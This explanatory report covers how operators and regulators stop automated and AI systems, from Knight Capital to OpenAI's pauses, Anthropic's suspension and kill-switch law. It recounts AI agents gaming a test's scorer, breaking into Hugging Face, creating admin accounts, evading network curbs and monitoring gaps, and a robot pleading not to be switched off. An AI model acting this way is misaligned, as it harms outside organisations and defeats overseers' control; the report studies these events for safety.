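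Financial markets can fall much faster than that. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The crash also affected the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, told the US Senate that the contract's price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop set off an automatic control that paused trading for five seconds.

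During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). The pause was meant to keep the falling price from triggering standing sell orders, which would have pushed it down further. Staff of the two regulators wrote, in a report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m., prices stabilised and then began to recover.

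Nobody can be certain that the pause caused the recovery, since there was no similar market without a pause to compare. But this was close to an ideal case for an automatic stop, because a five-second pause disrupts trading so little that an exchange can tolerate many needless ones, and no person could have assessed the situation in half a second.

The pause was also limited in scope. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program whose large sale had contributed to the fall kept selling until 2:51. The pause did not cover individual shares, where a second crisis had begun. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* describes more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier.

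Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such control over its software. On August 1, 2012, a fault stopped its order router from recognising when it had filled a customer's order, so the router kept sending more. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013), citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that in 45 minutes the router sent millions of unintended orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

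Knight had a tool for monitoring its financial risk. But the tool was not connected to the router, so orders did not stop when the firm exceeded its own limits, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault.

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) adds that Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened that morning. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The firm also had no procedures for responding to a serious incident. In one attempted repair, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

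Knight's staff tried to find out why the router was misbehaving before they stopped it, but the stream of unwanted trades was reason enough to stop it. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists, among the lessons for other brokers, that they need controls to halt a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior". Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was much less than its trading loss.

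### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now combines automatic detection with human decisions. It described its new procedure in August 2026 and repeated the main points in a letter to two members of Congress on September 2, The Next Web (2026) reports. The procedure has several stages, which the company explains in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

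1. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output.
2. They pass possible problems to more capable and expensive programs, which examine the model's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this monitoring brings up something concerning.
4. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
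5. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the system running, which follows from the formula when a failure would do far more harm than a needless stop. Knight in effect did the reverse, since its router kept running until somebody found the fault.

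OpenAI says it is "building toward monitoring systems with tiered responses for misalignment", and that its final goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. According to its technical report, OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. It is also setting thresholds for training, so that some misbehaviour leads to immediate containment, some to correction while training continues, and some to changes before the next training run.

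The two 30-minute periods can add up to an hour, which may be too long. According to the technical report's timeline, a Hugging Face server first revealed internal settings to the agents at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. By 5:04 they had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on their message board, so a team paged at 4:38 could have met the deadline and still been too late.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be right, because the agents had been breaking rules for weeks. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring, so it is weak evidence of how early the system would detect a different kind of attack. The absence of an alert also does not prove that a model is behaving, because all monitors miss some misbehaviour.

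The monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches.

### Why people hesitate

People may fail to switch off a system even when they have a clear rule and a working switch. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interacting people from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 85 people each worked with a small humanoid robot and could then switch it off. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, while everyone whose robot did not object switched it off. Those who switched off an objecting robot also took longer than those whose robot did not object.

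A few words from the robot were enough to change what people did, but the experiment does not show that 30% of people would leave a dangerous machine running. Nothing bad would happen if the robot stayed on, and the experimenter had told participants that they could switch it off if they liked, so some may have seen no reason to. With only 43 people, the true share could also be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. An operator can reduce this kind of influence by making sure that whoever decides whether to stop an agent doesn't have to discuss it with that agent.

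People may also trust a machine they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, making obvious mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door people had come in by, and all 26 followed its directions. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come.

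This study was also small, and some participants may have suspected that the fire was staged or assumed that an emergency robot knew a better exit. It tested whether people would follow a robot, not whether they would switch one off. Still, the invoice firm should expect that a clerk who has seen the agent make mistakes may keep trusting it under pressure.

Repeated false alarms reduce people's trust in the alarm. In a 1995 experiment, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. Only 8% of the invoice firm's alarms are genuine, so if its staff did the same, they would act on only 8% of them. An alarm that detects 90% of mass failures would then prevent only about 7% of those failures.

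The firm's staff would have understandable reasons for ignoring the alarm. It goes off about once every 92 working days, and after five alarms, nearly two years in, there is a 65% chance that all five were false. By then, staff could easily think the alarm is broken, although it is working as planned. The firm should tell them in advance that about 11 alarms in 12 will be false and explain why it wants them to respond anyway. It can also make responding less of a burden by holding payments for an hour instead of sending everyone home with a backlog. Repairing a monitor that gives false alarms because of faulty equipment also helps.

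### Who should be able to stop the system

Junior staff often notice a problem first. A nurse or an accounts clerk may see it hours before a manager does. But shutting down a system for weeks affects many people, and a clerk can't weigh all the consequences.

The firm can deal with this by separating the two decisions. Any clerk on duty should be able to hold payments without asking anyone, since a mistaken hold costs about $500. A named person in the IT department, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to stop the agent completely. The finance director, or a committee like Michigan's, can decide whether to retire it. Nobody whose bonus depends on the number of invoices the agent handles should be able to overrule a stop. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, who may isolate a system and who may approve its return.

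Staff need permission to stop the agent, and protection when they do. A clerk who stops it at every alarm will be wrong 11 times out of 12, and each time her colleagues will know that she interrupted their work. If she does nothing and the agent loses $1 million, people will mostly blame the agent. She therefore has a personal incentive to wait, even though stopping is better for the firm.

It would help if the firm promised in writing, before the first alarm, not to discipline anyone who stops the agent honestly and within the rules, even if nothing turns out to be wrong with the agent. The firm should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time. A central budget should cover the cost of a needless stop, so that the clerk's own department doesn't pay for it. The promise need not cover someone who stops the agent to spite a colleague or ignores a check that would have taken a minute.

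Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report concerns about an AI system, acknowledging each report, and telling the clinician what action followed. People who never hear what happened to their last report are less likely to make another.

The firm should also review cases where an alarm went off and nobody stopped the agent, including false alarms. If it investigates only the stops, its staff will learn that doing nothing is safer for them.

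## Carrying out a stop and returning to service

When the invoice firm decides to stop its agent, payments may still be on their way to the bank, nobody yet understands the fault, and suppliers are waiting for their money. The firm should agree in advance on the order for handling these problems, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence it needs later.

| Step | What the invoice firm does | Sign that the step has failed |
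|---|---|---|
| Contain | Revokes the agent's keys and asks the bank to hold pending payments | New payment requests keep reaching the bank |
| Confirm that activity has ended | Checks the bank's records and every server that might hold a copy | A copy nobody had listed makes a request days later |
| Preserve evidence | Copies the logs, settings and supplier file, and notes the model's exact version | Staff can't work out which payments the agent made, or why |
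| Tell those affected | Calls the suppliers and anyone who received money by mistake | A supplier discovers the problem first |
| Find the cause | Reproduces the fault on a test copy | Staff can describe the fault but can't make it happen again |
| Repair | Corrects the cause and anything the fault damaged | The fault returns, perhaps by another route |
| Set conditions for return | Writes down a test and a pass mark | Staff debate the pass mark after seeing the result |
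| Return in stages | Gives back the agent's powers a few at a time | Errors rise and nobody is allowed to go back a stage |

The firm has to tell the bank about the fault at once, while it carries out the other steps, since only the bank can hold the payments. Ending the agent's process may wipe its working memory, so if no money is going out, the firm should first copy that memory as evidence. If money is going out, the firm should stop the agent right away and accept that it may lose some evidence.

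Confirming that activity has ended is difficult. If a scheduler restarts the agent every hour, ten minutes without activity don't show that it has stopped for good. A rarely used copy is even harder to notice. If it makes a request every two days on average, it has about a 61% chance of making none during a full day of monitoring. The firm therefore needs a list of the agent's copies as well as a monitor. OpenAI stopped parts of its work three times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and had trouble with this step and several others.

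### The break-in at Hugging Face

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages through a shared software service. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage of the service. On July 5, OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the weakness it had found, reported it to the software's maker on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

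That restart failed because OpenAI had repaired a weakness in its software without understanding why the agents were looking for weaknesses. It later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, and OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. A separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. As long as agents face impossible tasks and get no credit for stopping, they have a reason to look for another weakness after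 one is repaired.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network finally led OpenAI to its agents. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that alert. During those hours, agents took control of another machine and created a new administrator account.

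OpenAI connected the two incidents on July 20, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. By then it could protect its own network but could not limit the damage at Hugging Face. The connection was possible because files had been saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

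Cleaning up took longer. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 message areas. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. They treated the shutdown as complete until July 29, when they found one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) still in use, with little traffic.

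Things the agents had left behind also caused harm. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this. For the invoice firm, the equivalent would be a forged supplier account that stays in the file after the agent is shut down, where a clerk could still pay it.

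OpenAI kept the main model's weights but moved them to restricted storage. This protects against reuse while preserving evidence, but it can also prevent investigators from using the model. METR and Redwood could not query it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The two organizations could read what the agents had done but could not rerun a task with one condition changed, which is the most direct way to test an explanation.

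OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. It then began a wider review of its models' activity. By October 23 it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of them probably did not know about the activity until OpenAI informed them.

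### The two-week pause in August

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned runs remained on hold.

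How well a partial stop works depends on whether it covers the activity that caused the harm. The attack on Hugging Face came from evaluations, mostly of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pause in training release models would not have prevented it. Immediately after the incident, however, OpenAI had also paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. This less publicised stop did cover the activity that led to the attack. The two-week training pause was more of a precaution about future models, since OpenAI had traced some of the bad behaviour to habits that grew stronger during training.

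OpenAI then reviewed its research workloads one by one, prioritizing safety research. Some resumed under new controls, and others stayed off until engineers had moved them to more isolated environments. This is a sensible approach because each workload restarts only after its own review, and a mistake affects only part of the company's work. But it makes the word "pause" hard to interpret. On the day OpenAI announced the pause, some work had never stopped, some had resumed, and a significant number of workloads for its Astra models were still paused.

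Outsiders therefore had reason to doubt how much had changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping. OpenAI says the restrictions brought "great cost and delays" to its research, though it gives no figures. Its customers lost little, because the pause did not affect the products they were already using.

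The largest run began on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

### The stop of September 20

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved eight days later. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, probably through a copying error. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report at length, and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* both give September 20.

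OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they had returned to the internet. Much of the improvement came from switching monitoring on. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on the July tests.

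OpenAI had expected the run to end automatically, but it didn't. This left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A rule OpenAI had published a month earlier gave staff 30 minutes to either show that a serious alert was false or pause the activity. If the rule applied to this alert, they were about two hours late.

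The delay seems to have done little harm, since the agent sent only about 20 questions. The same delay would be damaging if the first alert came late, because the July agents took only 26 minutes to get from Hugging Face's internal settings to working credentials. It would matter much less with more than a day's warning, which OpenAI says its current monitoring would have given in July.

An automatic stop can make people slower to act when it fails, because they may assume that no stop is needed if it hasn't triggered. The invoice firm can guard against this with a written instruction that the clerk on duty revokes the agent's keys if the agent is still running a minute after the monitor raises an alarm. The firm should also practise with the automatic stop disabled.

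After ending the run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning the model makes sense if penalising a behaviour during training doesn't reliably remove it. The decision also shows that a developer can resume a programme without bringing back the system that went wrong.

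### What changed before October 1

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident, and explained the restart in a post on October 23. In September it had said it would resume only after confirming that the gap in its network controls was closed and carrying out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

For the first condition, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and says either one would have prevented the September incident. For the second, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. The company patched the software, tightened the network and reported the flaws to the suppliers. It also improved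 its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The largest change was to remove live internet access from frontier training. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages, and agents may communicate with one another only when authorised. Operators can rely most on this kind of restriction because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But a model trained on stored pages may be less ready for the live web, where customers will use it.

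According to OpenAI's post, quoted in The Tribune, the testers found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from the company's monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take some effort, or easy ones that a monitor would notice. The easy routes are tolerable only if somebody acts on the alert, which was the step that failed in September.

Finding many flaws shows that the testers were good, but it also suggests that they may have missed some. An operator can estimate how many by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if its success rate was the same for all flaws, its 15 are about half of the total, which would be about 30. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so they missed about five. The true number is probably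 higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other too.

An operator can't replace such tests by waiting. Eleven days without an incident is no evidence that a paused system is safe to return to service, and it would be weak evidence even if the system had been running.

### What METR and Redwood had verified

METR and Redwood Research looked at OpenAI's systems in two separate exercises, and neither was a check of the October restart.

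| Exercise | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August | Agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly from July 7 to 13 | How well the safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs |
| Pilot review from July 21 to August 11, published on October 22 | The monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents as it stood on or before July 21 | Whether OpenAI's later patches work |

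In the pilot, the evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the evaluators' estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, so up to about a quarter of it could not have raised an alert.

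OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published, so the public had only OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring during the pilot, so the estimate is a poor guide to coverage on October 1.

### Anthropic's halt

In August Anthropic told Axios that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

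The two statements are hard to reconcile, even if Anthropic regarded its own halt as a precaution. Its models had already caused trouble in tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found escapes similar to OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded, while only two involved an OpenAI model.

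Like OpenAI, Anthropic chose which activities to halt and kept selling its products. The outside evaluations it halted are risky because testers often run a model with its safeguards lowered, but they are also one of the few ways for anyone else to check a developer's claims. A long halt would leave the public relying on the company's own tests when people had most reason to want independent ones. A better temporary measure would be to let outside testers continue in an environment with no route to the internet.

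### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's other stop that summer followed a June 12 order from the US Commerce Department to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for everyone, three days after launching Fable 5. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

American customers also lost the model, although the order was not aimed at them. Older Claude models were still available, so the damage depended on how much a customer had come to rely on the new one in three days and whether it had kept its earlier setup. For the invoice firm, an 18-day stop would mean about 12 working days without the model. If the firm had no other model and went back to using clerks, the stop would cost about $53,000 on the earlier figures. With a tested standby at an extra $1 per invoice, it would cost $6,000.

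This stop had a different restart condition from OpenAI's pauses, which OpenAI could end by repairing its systems and deciding that the repairs were good enough. Because the order concerned who could use the models, Anthropic could restore service only if the government relaxed the order or Anthropic found a way to separate permitted users from forbidden ones. Mythos 5 came back only for vetted institutions. Vetting would not have worked for a public product with a huge number of users, so the return of Fable 5 must have depended mainly on the government, and customers could not have predicted the date from the model's quality.

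### Cruise

A stop can also become permanent without anyone planning it. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in traffic, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car.

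On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. It said that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a crash.

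Cruise had a repair for the specific fault within about five weeks, but it still could not return to service. The suspension had no time limit, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could get its permits back. The department's complaint was partly about honesty, which a software update could not address. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that employees had played regulators a video of the accident but had not told them about the dragging, and that connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had meant to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the accident, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

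In 2024 Cruise tried to return to service in stages. It put cars back on the road in a few cities, first with human drivers and then with the software driving under human supervision. That December, GM stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

GM might have closed the business even without the accident. But for more than a year Cruise had large costs and almost no income from fares, while its rival Waymo kept carrying passengers. A company in that position can fail even if it fixes the fault. Cruise's best chance of a short stop was to tell regulators everything on the first day, because they would then have had only the software to judge.

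### Who decides that a system may return

In California, a public authority decided whether Cruise could resume driverless service, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training and will decide when its models may use the live internet again. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not described the improvements that would justify restoring access.

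Critics object that a company under commercial pressure will tend to judge its own repairs adequate. For that reason, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted in August that OpenAI's slowdown would last. Outside reviews don't fully meet the objection if the company sets their terms. In the pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

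Readers who commented on a copy of the August investigation titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* were harsher. One argued that nobody should call the result independent, because the evaluators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The same reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents. Others complained that the investigation covered only one week and relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

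OpenAI replies in part that it did involve outsiders. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and it says its own safety group and a board committee reviewed the repairs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would be as transparent as it could, but that other companies should decide whether to reveal flaws its agents had found in their systems. Developers also worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors.

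The evaluators defended parts of the arrangement. They took no payment for the August investigation, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data was insufficient. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt called the access to raw transcripts an excellent precedent.

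These replies justify keeping particular flaws and designs secret, but not keeping the pass mark private or preventing outsiders from checking it. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming its two conditions in September, before it met them. The first was specific enough for an outsider to verify, but the second, "additional red-teaming", had no pass mark, so OpenAI could have met it with almost any result. OpenAI also published its account 22 days after the restart, too late for objections to affect the decision. A developer could instead state how many escape attempts its testers will make and what result would prolong the pause, then let one outside group confirm the result before training resumes. This would reveal no trade secrets and might add only a few days.

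The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations into the causes of the most serious ones.

### Bringing back the invoice agent

The invoice firm also judges its own repairs, but its money is at stake and it can set a numerical standard. Suppose a corrupted supplier file caused a day of wrong payments, and the firm has restored the file and added a check for sudden changes. It first runs a test copy of the agent on the corrupted file. If the new check doesn't stop the wrong payments, the agent stays off.

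If the check works, the agent returns in three stages. The last column shows what each stage costs compared with going straight back to the usual $5,000 limit.

| Stage | Length | What the agent does | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 3 working days | Prepares payments for comparison, while clerks do the real work | $11,325 |
| Approval | 10 working days | Prepares payments, and clerks check and release each one | $12,750 |
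| Normal limits | From day 14 | Releases payments under $5,000 to known accounts | $0 |

The trial is long enough for the test that allows one error in 1,185 payments. The two early stages together cost $24,075, while a second day of mass failure under the normal limits would cost $340,000. So the slow return is worthwhile if there is more than about a 7% chance that the repair has failed and that the fault would return within those 13 days. Few firms could honestly estimate a lower chance straight after a mass failure.

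Thirteen good days would not show that the agent is free of rare faults. By the rule of three, they rule out only mass failures that happen more often than about one day in four. The stages mainly protect the firm while it finds out whether it has misunderstood the cause. The test with the corrupted file remains the best evidence that the repair works.

The firm should decide beforehand what would send the agent back a stage. Two wrong payments in one day during the approval stage might return it to the trial, and a single payment to an account missing from the supplier file might stop it again. Any clerk should be able to order either step without waiting for a meeting, but moving the agent forward should require the agreement of someone who didn't work on the repair.

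## Laws and government orders that require a stop

So far the invoice firm has decided for itself whether its agent keeps running, but a law can take part of that decision away. It can require a company to have a working way to stop a system, require the company to use it in certain circumstances, or let an official order a stop. A company can have a working stop mechanism for years without using it, and an official's order achieves little if nobody has built a way to carry it out.

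By December 2026 the European Union had enacted provisions of all these kinds, though most did not yet apply. The United States had no federal statute written to stop civilian AI systems, but its government had used an export law to stop two models.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The category includes software that ranks job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

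Because of that last condition, a supplier of surgical robots has to work out what the robot should do with an instrument inside a patient when somebody presses the button.

Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk purposes, so Article 14 would not require the invoice agent to have a stop button, even though the agent could lose $1 million in a day. If the firm used the same model to sort job applications, the article would apply. This distinction makes sense for a law that protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means a firm can't treat compliance as proof that it can stop its own systems.

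Article 20 of the Act also requires a supplier with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The Act takes its definition of risk from product safety law, where risk means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An occasional error therefore doesn't force a suspension, but the organisation can't wait for proof of harm. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to stop the system arguably lacks that authority.

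These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2, 2027, a European employer can lawfully use a recruitment system that has no stop button.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. It can evaluate a model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

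This procedure suits a months-long disagreement better than an emergency, because the Commission may first hold a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead of a restriction. It also concerns models on the European market, so it may not have applied to the unreleased research model that broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Weapons

The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023, requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NIST later used the verbs "disengage" and "deactivate" in its framework for civilian AI.

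The directive also calls for clear procedures by which trained operators can activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or request further input from the operator. This second rule matters most when communication fails, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop. It has to stop by itself, much as the invoice agent loses access when nobody renews its key. A missile a second from its target may have no safe state, so the decision that matters is whether to fire it.

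The directive is department policy, not an act of Congress, so the department can change it without a vote. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive most of that review if there is urgent military need.

### The order that stopped two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to issue an order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

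The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. This affects ordinary businesses as well as developers. If the invoice firm employed a Canadian clerk, it might have broken the rules by letting her work with an agent that called one of the two models. National Law Review advises companies to look for software that passes requests to a restricted model unnoticed, for instance because it automatically switches to the newest version.

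*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said officials had described only one method, and only verbally. As they described it, a user would ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same, and warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

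This is one side's account, and the government may have had evidence it could not share. But a developer that doesn't know the evidence can't repair the fault or effectively contest the order. Export control law also makes the order harder to contest, because it exempts most such decisions from the usual rules for court review of government agencies. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, Rozenshtein criticizes the United States for having enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

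Other countries have similar gaps. NEPIC calls the legal grounds for government shutdowns "muddled and fragmented". Britain could use its Export Control Act of 2002 in much the same way, although that law is meant mainly to keep risky technology from leaving the country. A member of Parliament has proposed an amendment that would deal directly with AI that escapes human control.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

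The bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 would create both a duty to be able to stop a system and a power to order a stop. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A company must meet three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
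- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The invoice firm would be exempt, but the developer of its model might not be. A developer that only publishes its weights for download would probably be exempt too, since offering a download is not obviously similar to running a hosted service. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the first limits might soon change. The updates would have to take into account how developers make weights available.

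Under the bill, each company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of a risk, but could decide against them. These measures include slowing the model, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

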